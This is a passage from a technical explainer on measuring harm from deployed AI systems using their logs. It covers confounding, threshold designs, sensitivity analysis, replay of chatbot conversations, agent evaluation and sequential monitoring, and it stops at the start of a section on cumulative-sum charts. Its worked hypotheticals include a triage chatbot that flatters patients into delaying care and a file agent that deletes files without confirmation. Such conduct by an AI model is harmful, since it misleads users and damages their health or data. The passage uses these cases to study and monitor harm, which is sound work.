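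An analyst can also cause confounding by leaving out a feature that the system recorded. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* simulates a team that does this. Its recommender first chooses at random, then personalises by one feature, then by two. The team decides that the second feature is not worth the engineering effort and retrains without it, using the same procedure that worked before. But the second feature influenced the recommendations in the latest log, so ignoring it now causes confounding, and the click rate falls. The rate recovers a day later, because each model learns only from the previous day's log. An analyst estimating harm therefore needs to adjust for the features used by the version that produced the log, even if the current version ignores some of them.

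The same paper describes a system in which one team's model predicts clicks and another's predicts sales after a click. The system multiplies the two predictions and shows the item with the highest result. If the teams use different features, each model omits something that influenced the choice, and an analyst has to adjust for both sets of features.

Even a complete list of features is useless if the action never varies among cases that share them. Suppose the triage assistant refers every high-risk patient, but nurses can overrule it. If they send home 2,000 of 20,000 high-risk patients, the hospitalisation rate after home advice has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, small enough to detect an effect of 4 points. Nurses have less reason to overrule a more accurate assistant, and those who trust it look less hard for a reason. If they send home only 20 patients, the standard error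 is 7 points, too large to detect the same effect.

Those 20 patients are also probably not typical, because a nurse who overrules a good model usually has information the model lacks. Suppose they all seem unusually well, and their risk is 4% after referral and 6% after home advice. In the log, the rate is 6% after home advice and 8% after referral. Home advice raises these patients' risk by half, but the logged rates make it seem to cut the risk by a quarter.

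Adjusting for the system's own predictions can replace a long list of inputs, as Krauth and colleagues showed for recommenders. The analyst compares outcomes among cases with the same prediction, then averages over the predictions:

average outcome under action *a* = Σ P(*s*) × (average outcome among cases with prediction *s* and action *a*).

Krauth and colleagues use the idea to train recommenders. They weight each logged rating by one divided by the probability of recommending that item given the predictions at the time, a probability the recommender can calculate. In simulations, this improved recommendations more than earlier corrections did. They also adapt the method to recommenders that never show anyone the same item twice, which is one way for overlap to fail. But if a fixed rule turns each triage score into advice, all patients with the same score get the same advice, and the analyst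 can't compare them with patients who had that score but got different advice.

### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Patients with almost the same score can get different advice if a threshold falls between their scores. Suppose the assistant's score is a patient's risk of hospitalisation after a referral, and it refers everyone at 5% or above. As before, home advice multiplies the risk by 1.5. Patients scoring between 4% and 5% stay at home and have an average hospitalisation rate of 6.75%. Those between 5% and 6% see a doctor and have a rate of 5.5%. The difference of 1.25 points understates the effect of home advice, because the referred patients were sicker to begin with. An analyst can instead fit a line to the outcomes on each side of the threshold and extend both lines to it, which gives rates of 7.5% and 5%. The gap of 2.5 points is the true effect for a patient with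 a score of 5%.

Statisticians call this a *regression discontinuity design*. For cases within a distance *h* of the threshold *t*, the analyst fits

outcome = *α* + *τB* + *γ*(*s* − *t*) + *β*(*s* − *t*)*B*,

where *s* is the score, *B* is 1 for cases below the threshold and 0 for the rest, and *τ* is the effect. The analyst does not have to record every confounder or find patients with equal scores and different advice. The assumption is that, apart from the advice, nothing relevant changes abruptly at the threshold. It would fail if patients learned which answers secure an appointment, and an unusual number of scores just above 5% would be a warning sign.

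Extending the lines to the edge of the data makes the estimate noisier. If scores are evenly spread, detecting the 2.5-point effect with 80% power takes about 12,000 patients with scores between 4% and 6%, four times as many as a randomised comparison needs. The result also applies only to borderline patients, as it does with a slightly randomised threshold.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) applied this design to a system that predicts whether students will graduate from high school on time. The state gave each student in grades 5 to 8 a score and a label of low, moderate or high risk, and recommended that schools help high-risk students first. A student was labelled high risk if the predicted probability of graduating on time, plus an error margin of about 0.03, fell below 0.785.

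The labels were informative. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk ones. A raw comparison would therefore suggest that the high-risk label cuts graduation by at least 13 points. Near the threshold, the estimated effect of changing a label from moderate to high is positive:

| Distance from threshold | Students | Change in graduation rate | 95% interval |
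|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.005 | 952 | +5.7 points | −4 to +15.5 |
| Up to 0.01 (main analysis) | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Up to 0.02 | 3,461 | +2.4 points | −2.5 to +7.3 |

The scores did not bunch at the threshold, and the students on either side had similar attendance and backgrounds. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the label may have helped but that they cannot rule out no effect. The main interval includes a harm of two points, and the estimate halves when the range of scores doubles. The data covered about 215,000 students, but fewer than 1% were close enough to the threshold for the main analysis. That analysis had 80% power only for effects of about 10 points or more.

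The study measured the effect of a label, which may differ from the effect of having the system at all. Schools could see the scores as well as the labels, so they might have treated students on both sides of the threshold alike. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the state never prescribed how schools should act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded the help students received. Even with a precise estimate of zero, researchers could not have told whether the help didn't work or students never received it.

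Perdomo and colleagues compared the system with a simpler policy by assuming that help would raise the chance of graduating by the same few points for every student either policy selected. The system used individual information as well as facts about schools and districts, and the 11% of students it ranked at highest risk had a graduation rate of 61%. If the state had used only the school and district facts, the 11% at highest risk would have had a rate of 68%. Under the assumption, the two policies do equally well. The assumption may be true, but no one can confirm it from the logs.

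### Past experiments and version changes

An *instrument* is something that changes which action people receive but has no other connection with the outcome. A past experiment can serve as one, even if its designers had another purpose and nobody knows why particular patients got particular advice.

Suppose an old A/B test randomly assigned high-risk triage patients to a version that sends 10% of them home or a version that sends 5% home, and their hospitalisation rates were 8.4% and 8.2%. The extra 5% of patients sent home account for the whole difference, so being sent home raises their hospitalisation rate by 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4 percentage points. This holds even if an unrecorded symptom influenced the advice. It requires that the versions affect health only through their advice, and that the less cautious version would not refer anyone whom the more cautious version sends home. The estimate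 applies only to patients whose advice depends on the version.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies errors. With 10,000 patients per version, the difference of 0.2 points has a standard error of 0.39, so the estimated effect of 4 points has a standard error of 7.8. Using a release date as the instrument is riskier, because other things change over time. If a flu outbreak after the release adds another 0.2 points to the hospitalisation rate, the estimated effect doubles to 8 points. Analysts can estimate the outbreak's effect from clinics that kept the old version, provided it raised hospitalisation rates there by the same amount.

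Wisconsin retrained its model every year, so similar students could get different predictions in different years. Perdomo and colleagues used these changes to look for any effect of the predictions on graduation, including effects away from the thresholds. If the predictions influenced graduation, they should help to forecast it even after accounting for the features that produced them. Adding the predictions to a forecast based on those features raised its AUC only from 0.862 to 0.863. This is weak evidence against an effect, because each year's model was deterministic and the models may have differed too little to reveal one.

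### Repeated interactions with a platform

A platform can produce useful variation without any experiment. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, give conditions under which an outside auditor could use it to measure how recommendations affect users. Their model is

*x*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ₋₁) + *g*(*u*ₜ₋₁) + *ξ*ₜ

*u*ₜ = *h*(*x*ₜ) + *r*(*u*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is what a user watches in a week, *u* is what the platform recommends, and *ξ* is an outside shock, such as a news event. The auditor wants to know *g*, the effect of the recommendations. The platform's rules, *h* and *r*, can be deterministic.

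Suppose a platform recommends one crime video for every hour of crime videos a user watched this week, plus half the number it recommended to that user last week. Two users each watch ten hours this week. Last week, the first got 20 recommendations after watching a lot, and the second got none after watching nothing. The platform now recommends 20 videos to the first user and 10 to the second. If the first user watches seven hours next week and the second watches six, the auditor can attribute the extra hour to the ten extra recommendations.

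This comparison depends on shocks in two consecutive weeks. Last week's shock made the recommendations differ, and this week's brought the two users to the same ten hours. Cheng and colleagues prove that two consecutive shocks are enough if they are independent and can move consumption to any level, and if the platform responds to them strongly enough. The platform must also carry part of its response over to the next week, because if it responded only to this week's viewing, both users would get ten recommendations. One shock is not enough in general, but it can be when all the relationships are linear and the auditor has a longer history for each user.

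The model also assumes that last week's viewing affects next week's only through this week's viewing and recommendations. If the first user is a long-standing fan returning to old habits, the auditor will wrongly blame the recommendations. Adjusting for more history reduces this error but soon leaves too few observations of each possible history. In a simulated recommender whose users were influenced by their last three recommendations, adjusting for three past ratings left 4 of 27 combinations with no observations after 751 rounds. Adjusting for only the latest rating gave an estimate within 0.1 of the true value on a five-point scale. These tests used simulated users, so it is uncertain how well the assumptions fit a real platform. The method also doesn't work for a triage app that most patients open once.

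### Random clicks on a fixed ranking

The method that Tanaka and colleagues propose for deterministic rankings relies on chance in what users click. It multiplies each outcome that follows a click by

(probability of a click on the item under the new policy) / (probability of a click on it under the deployed policy).

In one of the paper's examples, an item has a 20% chance of a click under the deployed policy and a 48% chance under the new one, so its weight is 48/20, or 2.4. If the item is a diet video that harms 1% of the people who click on it, the logs show harm to 0.2% of the people shown the video, and the weighted estimate for the new policy is 0.48%.

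The operator has to predict the 48% without showing these users the new ranking. If the click model predicts 36% instead, the estimate misses a quarter of the harm. In simulations with 1,000 logged rankings, click probabilities estimated from the log worked almost as well as the true ones. Another test used viewing records from the video app Kuaishou, with simulated clicks. In that test, some bias remained when both policies were deterministic, because some items had no chance of a click under the old policy, but the method still beat the standard estimators. It cannot count harm to people who see a disturbing title or image and never click.

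### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

After adjusting for everything on record, an analyst can calculate how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to overturn the result. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use a common version of this *sensitivity analysis*, which assumes that

1/Γ ≤ [*e*/(1 − *e*)] ÷ [*e*ᵤ/(1 − *e*ᵤ)] ≤ Γ.

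Here *e* is the probability of the action given the recorded information, and *e*ᵤ is the probability given the hidden cause as well. A Γ of 1 means no hidden confounding. With a Γ of 1.5, the hidden cause can multiply or divide the odds of an action by up to 1.5, so a high-risk patient with a 10% chance of home advice given the recorded information could have a chance of 7% to 14% given the hidden cause as well.

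Suppose nurses had made the decisions in the triage log instead of a random draw. The 78,000 patients sent home had 1,380 hospitalisations. Judging by referred patients in the same risk groups, they would have had 920 after a referral, which again gives a harm of 460. But they may have differed from the referred patients in ways nobody recorded. For outcomes this rare, the assumption means that their risk after a referral could have been anywhere from the referred patients' risk divided by Γ to that risk multiplied by Γ. With a Γ of 1.5, the 920 could be anything from 613 to 1,380.

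| Γ | Deployed policy or referral for all, per 100,000 | Home advice for all or referral for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +460 | +1.20 points |
| 1.2 | +276 to +613 | +0.65 to +1.80 points |
| 1.5 | 0 to +767 | 0 to +2.62 points |
| 2 | −460 to +920 | −0.83 to +3.88 points |

These ranges do not include sampling error, and a larger log would not narrow them. The harm could be zero at a Γ of 1.5 because home advice appears to raise the risk by half in both groups. The log would look the same if the advice had no effect but patients who were going to end up in hospital anyway had 1.5 times other patients' odds of being sent home.

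A factor of 1.5 is small compared with the influence of the recorded risk groups. Across all patients, the odds of home advice are about 3.5 to 1. For high-risk patients they are 1 to 9, or 32 times lower. A hidden cause much weaker than the risk group could therefore explain the whole estimate.

It is easier to judge whether such a cause is plausible once somebody names it. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) gives this as a reason to model hidden causes explicitly. In triage, a nurse who hears a patient struggling for breath will probably refer that patient. The patients sent home are then healthier than their records suggest, and the true harm is above 460. The true harm could be zero only if a hidden cause led nurses to send home patients who are sicker than their records suggest. This could happen if people who live far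 from a clinic have worse health and nurses are reluctant to make them travel.

Other evidence can help set Γ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) suggests using the smallest Γ at which the lower bound on the effect is no higher than a credible lower bound from an instrument. If an old experiment showed that universal home advice adds at least 0.65 points, the triage analyst would set Γ to 1.2.

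Hidden causes can distort estimates more when each person receives a series of actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods that apply the limit separately to each decision. The possible errors multiply, so with a Γ of 1.5 and five decisions, the weight on one person's history could be wrong by a factor of up to 7.6.

### When to report a range or no estimate

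A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the same kind would narrow it to one value. When several values would still fit, the operator should report their range and the assumptions behind it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when its sensitivity range is narrow and collecting better data when it is wide. But any range becomes narrow if the analyst picks a Γ close enough to 1, so the analyst also needs to justify the choice of Γ.

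A range that includes zero can still support a decision. Hess and colleagues choose the policy with the best worst case. With a Γ of 2, the triage data no longer show whether home advice does harm, but the hospitalisation rate could be as high as 5.8% if everyone were given home advice, compared with 3.3% if everyone were referred. An operator who wants to limit the worst case would refer everyone, if there were enough appointments.

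The hardest case is a deterministic assistant with no threshold to exploit, no earlier version and no past experiment. It sends home all 80,000 low-risk patients, and 1,200 of them go to hospital. Nobody knows how many would have gone to hospital if all had been referred, so the assistant could have caused up to 1,200 hospitalisations or prevented up to 78,800. If doctors are confident that referral would not increase these patients' overall risk, the range narrows to between zero and 1,200 extra hospitalisations. The upper limit is useful even without that assumption, because the assistant cannot have caused more hospitalisations than occurred. If only three of these patients had gone to hospital, the operator could rule out a large harm of this kind without further analysis.

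The effect of home advice on high-risk patients cannot be identified from these logs, because this assistant never sends those patients home. The operator should report this and say what evidence would make the effect identifiable, such as records from a comparable service that does send some high-risk patients home. An outcome model would give a single estimate, but only by extrapolating from low-risk patients to much sicker ones.

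## Chatbots and other systems that generate their outputs

Almost every answer a chatbot writes appears only once in its logs, whereas each of the triage assistant's two actions appears thousands of times. A chatbot builds each answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If a model gave each of 200 tokens a probability of 80%, the answer would have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. If a new model gave each of those tokens 85%, the answer would have an importance weight of about 184,000. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, notes that small shifts in token probabilities can therefore let a few samples dominate an estimate.

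In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) weighted whole answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. One of the policies they evaluated was a copy of the model that had produced the log. All its weights should have been 1, but its effective sample size was only 26% of the number of cases because the recomputed probabilities were unreliable. Even random errors of about 8% in each token's probability reduce the effective sample size for 200-token answers to about 28%.

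Landesberg and Narayan then stabilised the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80%. The estimates still ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing. The log contained too few answers of the kind the other models would write. For models that differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19–49% of logged answers fell within a range that covers 90% of the new model's own answers. The effective sample size can't be used to detect this gap, because it depends only on logged answers.

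Generating fresh answers from each model worked much better. A cheap model judge, calibrated against a small sample of more expensive ratings, scored the answers, and this method ordered 94% of pairs correctly. But the expensive ratings came from another model, GPT-5. A judge can rate any text, but estimating a harm such as hospitalisation still requires data on what happened to people who read the answers.

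Chatbot users often choose which model to use, or routing software chooses for them. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a router can make a larger model look worse by sending it harder questions. Each answer also influences what the user asks next.

### An experiment in every exchange

Most chatbots draw their answers at random, so the same question could have received a different answer. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, use this randomness to measure the effect of a feature of the answers, such as flattery. For each exchange, the operator logs the answer shown, the outcome, one alternative answer the system could have shown, and the ratio of the two answers' probabilities of being shown. These records make it possible to treat each exchange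 as an experiment with one participant.

Suppose a new version of the triage assistant writes its advice freely, and some answers flatter patients by praising their judgement of their own symptoms. Flattered patients put off seeing a doctor, which raises their risk of hospitalisation as much as home advice did, from 1% to 1.5% for low-risk patients and from 8% to 12% for high-risk ones. The assistant flatters 60% of low-risk patients and 20% of high-risk ones, but the operator has no record of which group any patient is in.

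For each of 100,000 patients, the assistant draws two answers independently and shows the first. Software labels both answers as flattering or plain.

| Answer shown | Answer not shown | Patients | Hospitalisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Plain | 22,400 | 672 (3.0%) |
| Plain | Flattering | 22,400 | 448 (2.0%) |
| Flattering | Flattering | 29,600 | 528 (1.8%) |
| Plain | Plain | 25,600 | 1,152 (4.5%) |

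Athey and colleagues use only the mixed pairs, in the first two rows, to estimate the effect of flattery. Chance alone decided which of the two answers each of these patients saw, so the two groups are alike in risk and everything else. In these pairs, flattery raises the hospitalisation rate by 1.0 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.15. The analyst has to drop the other pairs because they contain no contrast, and counting them as zeros would shrink the estimate to 0.45 points. Comparing all flattering answers with all plain ones would make flattery seem to protect patients, with hospitalisation rates of 2.3% for flattering answers and 3.3% for plain ones.

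The unseen answers also provide a check for confounding. Among patients who saw a flattering answer, 3.0% went to hospital if the unseen answer was plain and 1.8% if it was flattering. The unseen answer can't have affected their health, so the gap arises because the assistant flatters healthier patients more often. The analyst can detect this without knowing what makes those patients healthier.

#### What the estimate means

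The estimate of 1.0 point applies to patients for whom the assistant produced one flattering answer and one plain one. Only 14% of them are at high risk, versus 20% of all patients, because the assistant seldom flatters high-risk patients. Flattering everyone instead of no one would add 1.2 points. The estimate directly gives the effect of a narrower policy, in which the operator always shows the plain answer from a mixed pair. This would prevent about 224 hospitalisations per 100,000 patients.

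The estimate also includes the effects of whatever else tends to appear in this assistant's answers when it flatters. If flattering answers often leave out the advice to call a doctor when symptoms get worse, some of the harm may come from the omission. An instruction to stop flattering would then prevent less harm than the estimate suggests, unless it also restored the missing advice. The analyst can look at mixed pairs where both answers contain the advice or both omit it. But these pairs may come from different kinds of patients, and other unrecorded features may still vary with flattery. If the assistant always drops the advice when it flatters, there are no such pairs, and the analyst can't use the log to separate the two effects.

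#### When the ratio matters

Suppose ranking software chooses between the two answers after the assistant has written them. With mixed pairs, it shows the flattering answer to 80% of low-risk patients and 40% of high-risk ones. The mixed pairs now give rates of 2.3% after flattering answers and 3.3% after plain ones, and the harm is hidden again. The analyst can correct this with

estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *sᵢyᵢ*/*Pᵢ*,

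where *n* is the number of mixed pairs, *s* is 1 if the patient saw the flattering answer and −1 otherwise, *y* is the outcome, and *P* is the probability with which the software chose the answer it showed. This is IPS applied to a choice between two answers, so the weights stay small. It brings the rates back to 3.0% and 2.0%.

With two independent draws from the same model, *P* is always one half, because either answer was equally likely to come first. This holds even if the model assigns one text a thousand times the probability of the other. Calculating the ratio from the two texts' probabilities, as Athey and colleagues suggest when an operator calls a chatbot twice, would distort the estimate here.

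#### Extra calls and ways to fail

Logging one alternative doubles the number of answers the model must generate, though the second call can run later, in cheaper batches and for only a sample of patients. An operator who wants the effect on all patients can instead replay each question many times to estimate how often the assistant flatters that patient. Athey and colleagues recommend continuing until the kind of answer the patient saw has come up *r* times. If this takes *T* calls, *T*/*r* is an unbiased estimate of one divided by the probability of that kind of answer. With *r* = 5, the triage operator needs ten calls per patient on average. Weighting every patient by *T*/*r* gives rates of 3.6% if all patients are flattered and 2.4% if none are. The operator should not apply these weights to mixed pairs of independent draws, where the probability is already one half.

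Patients whom the assistant almost always or almost never flatters need many calls and get very large weights. Athey and colleagues exclude these patients, which changes the population the estimate describes. The method fails altogether without overlap, for example if the software always shows the higher-scoring answer.

Replays must also use the same model version, instructions and randomness setting as the original exchange, which may be impossible once a provider has withdrawn the model. The operator can test whether the replays match the original system by comparing them with the answers patients saw. Among patients whose replays are flattering 60% of the time, about 60% should have seen a flattering answer. Athey and colleagues support the method with proofs and a mathematical example about loan requests, so its accuracy with a live chatbot is still uncertain.

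The same design can compare two models. Both answer each question, and the user sees one of the answers, chosen at random. But an operator may be willing to override users' choice of model only in a small experiment. The operator then still needs a way to use the much larger log, in which users chose the model themselves.

### A small experiment and a replay

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine three sources of data: a large log in which users chose their own model, a small experiment that assigned models at random, and a replay that runs each model on stored questions. They prove that the experiment and the replay together are enough to identify each model's average outcome, though the log can make the estimate more precise.

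The experiment shows how people fare after different answers, and the replay shows which answers each model gives. In symbols,

value of model *a* = average over questions *x* and answers *m* that model *a* generates of *r*(*x*, *m*),

where *r*(*x*, *m*) is the average outcome in the experiment after answer *m* to question *x*.

Suppose a triage service offers two chatbots, and the only relevant difference between their answers is whether they list warning signs. In an experiment with 10,000 patients, 2% go to hospital after an answer that lists warning signs and 4% after one that doesn't. When the operator replays the stored questions, the first chatbot lists warning signs in 90% of its answers and the second in 60%. The hospitalisation rate is therefore 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 4% = 2.2% for the first chatbot and 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 4% = 2.8% for the second.

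The experiment alone could also compare the chatbots, but the standard error of the 0.6-point difference would be 0.31. Adding the replay reduces it to 0.13, which would otherwise require six times as many patients. The replay helps because the analyst no longer has to use the experiment to estimate how often each chatbot gives warnings. The gain depends on the analyst having identified everything in the answers that affects health.

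The proof makes several assumptions. The experiment must assign models at random to people who resemble the population of interest. The replay must reproduce what each model would have written in use, including the effects of any documents or memory it had access to, and the experiment must contain the same kinds of answers. A given answer must have the same effect on a given person whether or not that person chose the model. The model must affect people only through its answer, which would not hold if patients followed the same advice more readily from a model with a better reputation. Any hidden characteristics of the user must influence the answer only through the recorded question.

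Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of using the log. One test used 48 news articles. Twenty models summarised each article, and a model judge scored the summaries. Jin and Syrgkanis drew artificial logs and experiments from the results, and measured how much score, on a scale from 0 to 1, a reader would lose by using the model each method chose for an article.

| Logged cases | Randomised cases | Experiment only | Log only | Both pooled |
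|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when there were only 20 randomised cases, but with 200 the experiment did slightly better without it. The log alone also did well, which suggests that the confounding built into this test rarely changed which model looked best. Confounding in operators' own logs may change the result more often.

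The methods ranked differently at estimating each model's average score, a task closer to estimating harm. The most accurate of four methods at this task was the worst of the six at choosing a model for each article. It used the log only to learn a compact description of the texts, then learned the scores from the experiment. Its typical error was 0.020, compared with 0.048 for pooling and 0.084 for the experiment alone.

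It also did badly in a test on software repairs when the score depended heavily on whether the repair worked. The descriptions it had learned from the log captured the size, location and focus of each repair, which are weak indicators of success. An operator whose log mainly records how users rate an answer's tone could likewise overlook harm caused by a missing warning.

The assumption about hidden influences limits the result to single exchanges. A frightened patient and a calm one may ask the same first question and get the same answer, but they will reply to it differently, so the patient's state of mind will influence the chatbot's second answer. Jin and Syrgkanis state that their assumption generally fails in conversations with several rounds.

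### Old conversations and new models

Replay has a further problem from the second turn onwards, because the old model helped to write the conversation. OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the candidate model write a new one. The candidate writes only that reply, so the earlier turns still come from the user and the old model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes tests of these forecasts on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

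Testing a new chatbot by having it continue an old chatbot's conversations can make the new one look safer than it is. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 triage patients are breathless but mention it only if asked. The old chatbot asks 90% of them, the new one would ask half, and both refer every patient who reports breathlessness. When the new chatbot takes over the old conversations at the second turn, 4,500 patients have already reported the symptom, so it misses only 500, compared with the 2,500 it would miss in use.

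An operator can't replay the rest of the conversation either, because the patient's recorded replies answer questions that the new chatbot may never have asked. *CONFETTI* (2025) describes a related bias in its benchmark for chatbots that call software tools. The benchmark gives each model a correct conversation history, which the model can imitate and so score too highly on later turns. An operator could have another model play the patient, but then the result depends on how realistically that model reacts.

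People also change which questions they ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that an experiment can miss an improvement when users have learned not to ask for things the old model did badly. An experiment could miss harm for the same reason. If the old chatbot always refused to suggest drug doses, few patients still ask for them, so old conversations and the first weeks of a live test would not reveal that the new one suggests dangerous doses. An experiment has to run until users have discovered what the new model will do.

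### Comparing users of the same version

When a company gives everyone a new model on the same day, it has no group left on the old one. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, proposes comparing people who use the same version for different tasks, since an update rarely improves every task equally. Each person's exposure to quality is

exposure = Σ (share of the person's past use on a task) × (the version's quality rating on that task).

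The analyst subtracts the average exposure for each version and compares people within versions. This removes the influence of marketing campaigns or seasonal changes that affect all users equally. The analyst takes task shares from an earlier period and keeps them fixed, because people may move towards tasks that the new version does well.

Tribbia tested the method on synthetic data for 100,000 users over 26 weeks and three versions. The method recovered 81–88% of a known effect on how often people used the product. A correction for errors in the usage shares brought the estimate to 1.02 times the true effect, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 1.11. The method recovered only 62% when it used current usage shares instead of earlier ones. It was less accurate for the risk that users would leave, the outcome most like a harm. It overestimated the effect on that risk by 36%, and by 58% after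 the correction.

The tests don't show whether people who do different tasks are otherwise comparable. In the synthetic data, the coding rating rises from 3.50 to 4.41 and the creative writing rating from 2.79 to 3.77. At the start, someone who spends 80% of the time coding and 20% writing has an exposure 0.43 points higher than someone who does the reverse. At the end, the difference is 0.38 points. The method therefore mostly compares programmers with writers, and only slightly compares people whom the updates affected differently. Tribbia acknowledges that the method fails if programmers' use was growing faster for some other reason.

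An operator could adapt the design to estimate harm by replacing quality ratings with error rates for each task. The evidence would be most convincing if an update made the system much worse at one task, people who relied on it for that task began to suffer more harm, and the extra harm disappeared after a repair.

### Agents

An agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching the web, running code and editing files. Each action changes the state in which the agent takes the next one. These changes can persist, as when the agent deletes a file, so an early mistake can cause harm much later through steps that look reasonable by themselves. Frauen and colleagues describe evaluating such sequences from logs as an open problem, partly because confounders such as task difficulty keep influencing both the agent's choices and what it sees next.

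IPS extends to whole sequences in principle. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the weight as

*w* = Π *π*(*aₜ* | *hₜ*) / *p*(*aₜ* | *hₜ*),

where the product runs over the steps, *aₜ* is the action at step *t* and *hₜ* is everything the agent has seen and done before it. The environment's own randomness cancels out, because it responds in the same way to the same actions whichever agent takes them. But the weights grow exponentially with the number of steps.

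Suppose an old agent picks each of two options half the time at every step, and a new one picks the first option 66% of the time. In a log of 100,000 tasks, the effective sample size is about 38,000 if each task has 10 steps, 760 if it has 50, and 6 if it has 100. Real agents choose among far more than two actions, so the effective sample size can shrink much faster as tasks get longer.

*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to avoid the long product. Each combination of state and action gets a single weight, which is its share of visits under the new policy divided by its share in the log. If the new policy always gives home advice, the long product for the earlier example of a high-risk patient sent home five times in a row would be 100,000. With the single weight, if home advice to patients who have been ill for a month made up 1% of the log and 20% of visits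 under the new policy, each such visit would have a weight of 20.

The state must then contain everything from the past that affects what happens next, which for an agent could include every file and open web page. The analyst also has to estimate how often the new agent would reach each state without running it. Overlap must hold for these states too.

Liu and colleagues instead train a model of the environment on logged tasks and let the new agent act inside it. They report that this ranks agents correctly on several benchmarks without running them in the real environment. Errors can still carry from one simulated step to the next, and the simulator, like any outcome model, is least reliable for actions that the old agent rarely took. These are often the actions that worry operators, such as running an unfamiliar command that erases data.

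Evaluating each turn separately is less ambitious but easier to defend. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats the action as a choice of tool and style rather than a whole text, which avoids working with the tiny probabilities of whole texts. The study had logs from only 23 sessions, and a model had to reconstruct the propensities, so it does not claim to estimate long-run effects without bias. It can't show whether a style that users rate highly today makes them ignore the coach next month.

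An operator who controls the agent can avoid long products of weights by randomising one step in each task. Suppose an agent that manages files normally deletes them without asking. At one randomly chosen deletion per task, it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation first. The weight is 2 however long the task is, and the amount of data lost by the end reflects everything that happened after the toss. The result measures the effect of asking once. Asking before every deletion could prevent less harm per request if users got used to the requests.

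## Monitoring over time and deciding when to act

A system that was safe at launch can become dangerous later because the model, the patients or the people who use its advice change. The operator therefore has to keep estimating the harm and decide after each estimate whether to act. Ordinary statistical tests are poorly suited to these repeated checks because their error rates hold only when the data are tested once.

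Suppose the triage operator compares a new version of the assistant with the old one every morning, using all the data so far, and plans to withdraw the new version as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the versions are equally safe, one test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to 19% with ten evenly spaced tests and 37% with a hundred, because the measured difference fluctuates by chance and each test is another opportunity for it to cross the threshold. Testing each day's patients separately is worse, with a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days.

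*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes this habit, known as peeking, at Netflix. Engineers there try new software on a small random group of users and compare it with the previous version on another group. The company's tool used tests designed to be run once, but developers ran them repeatedly to catch faults early. Waiting for a fixed date would have avoided the false alarms from repeated testing but left users exposed to any serious fault until then.

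### Intervals that stay valid at every look

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each look, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The operator can check it daily and stop whenever the result is clear. One standard version is

estimate ± *s* × √{ [(1 + *nρ*²)/(*n*²*ρ*²)] × ln[(1 + *nρ*²)/*α*²] },

where *n* is the number of cases so far, *s* is the standard deviation of one case's contribution to the estimate, and *α* is the false alarm rate, here 5%. The operator fixes *ρ* in advance to choose when the interval is most precise compared with an ordinary one, which happens when *nρ*² is about 8. The interval then extends about 3.0 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. The formula is exact for normally distributed data with a known *s*. For rare harms it is an approximation that needs a reasonable number of harm events.

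After 100,000 patients, the ordinary confidence interval for extra hospitalisations under the deployed assistant, compared with referring everyone, ran from about 210 to 710. A confidence sequence tuned to that sample size gives about 80 to 840, which still excludes zero.

If there is no difference to detect, a test that stops only when it detects one will usually run forever. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a rule that stops the test once any remaining difference must be too small to matter. This also puts an upper limit on the number of users the test needs.

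They also compare whole distributions instead of averages. A new version can leave the average delay before a film starts unchanged while lengthening the longest delays, which are the most likely to drive users away. For a single check of *n* users, every point of the measured distribution lies within √[ln(2/*α*)/(2*n*)] of the true one with probability at least 1 − *α*. With 10,000 users and *α* = 0.05, this margin is 1.4 percentage points. It is wider for repeated checks. Comparing distributions also helps an operator monitor loneliness among chatbot users, because an update could make the loneliest tenth lonelier while making everyone else slightly less lonely.

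### The cumulative-sum chart

Confidence sequences suit a new release, where any harm is present from the first day. They are slower to detect a fault that appears after a long safe period, because the earlier good results dilute the bad ones. The *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, avoids this by discarding evidence of past safety.

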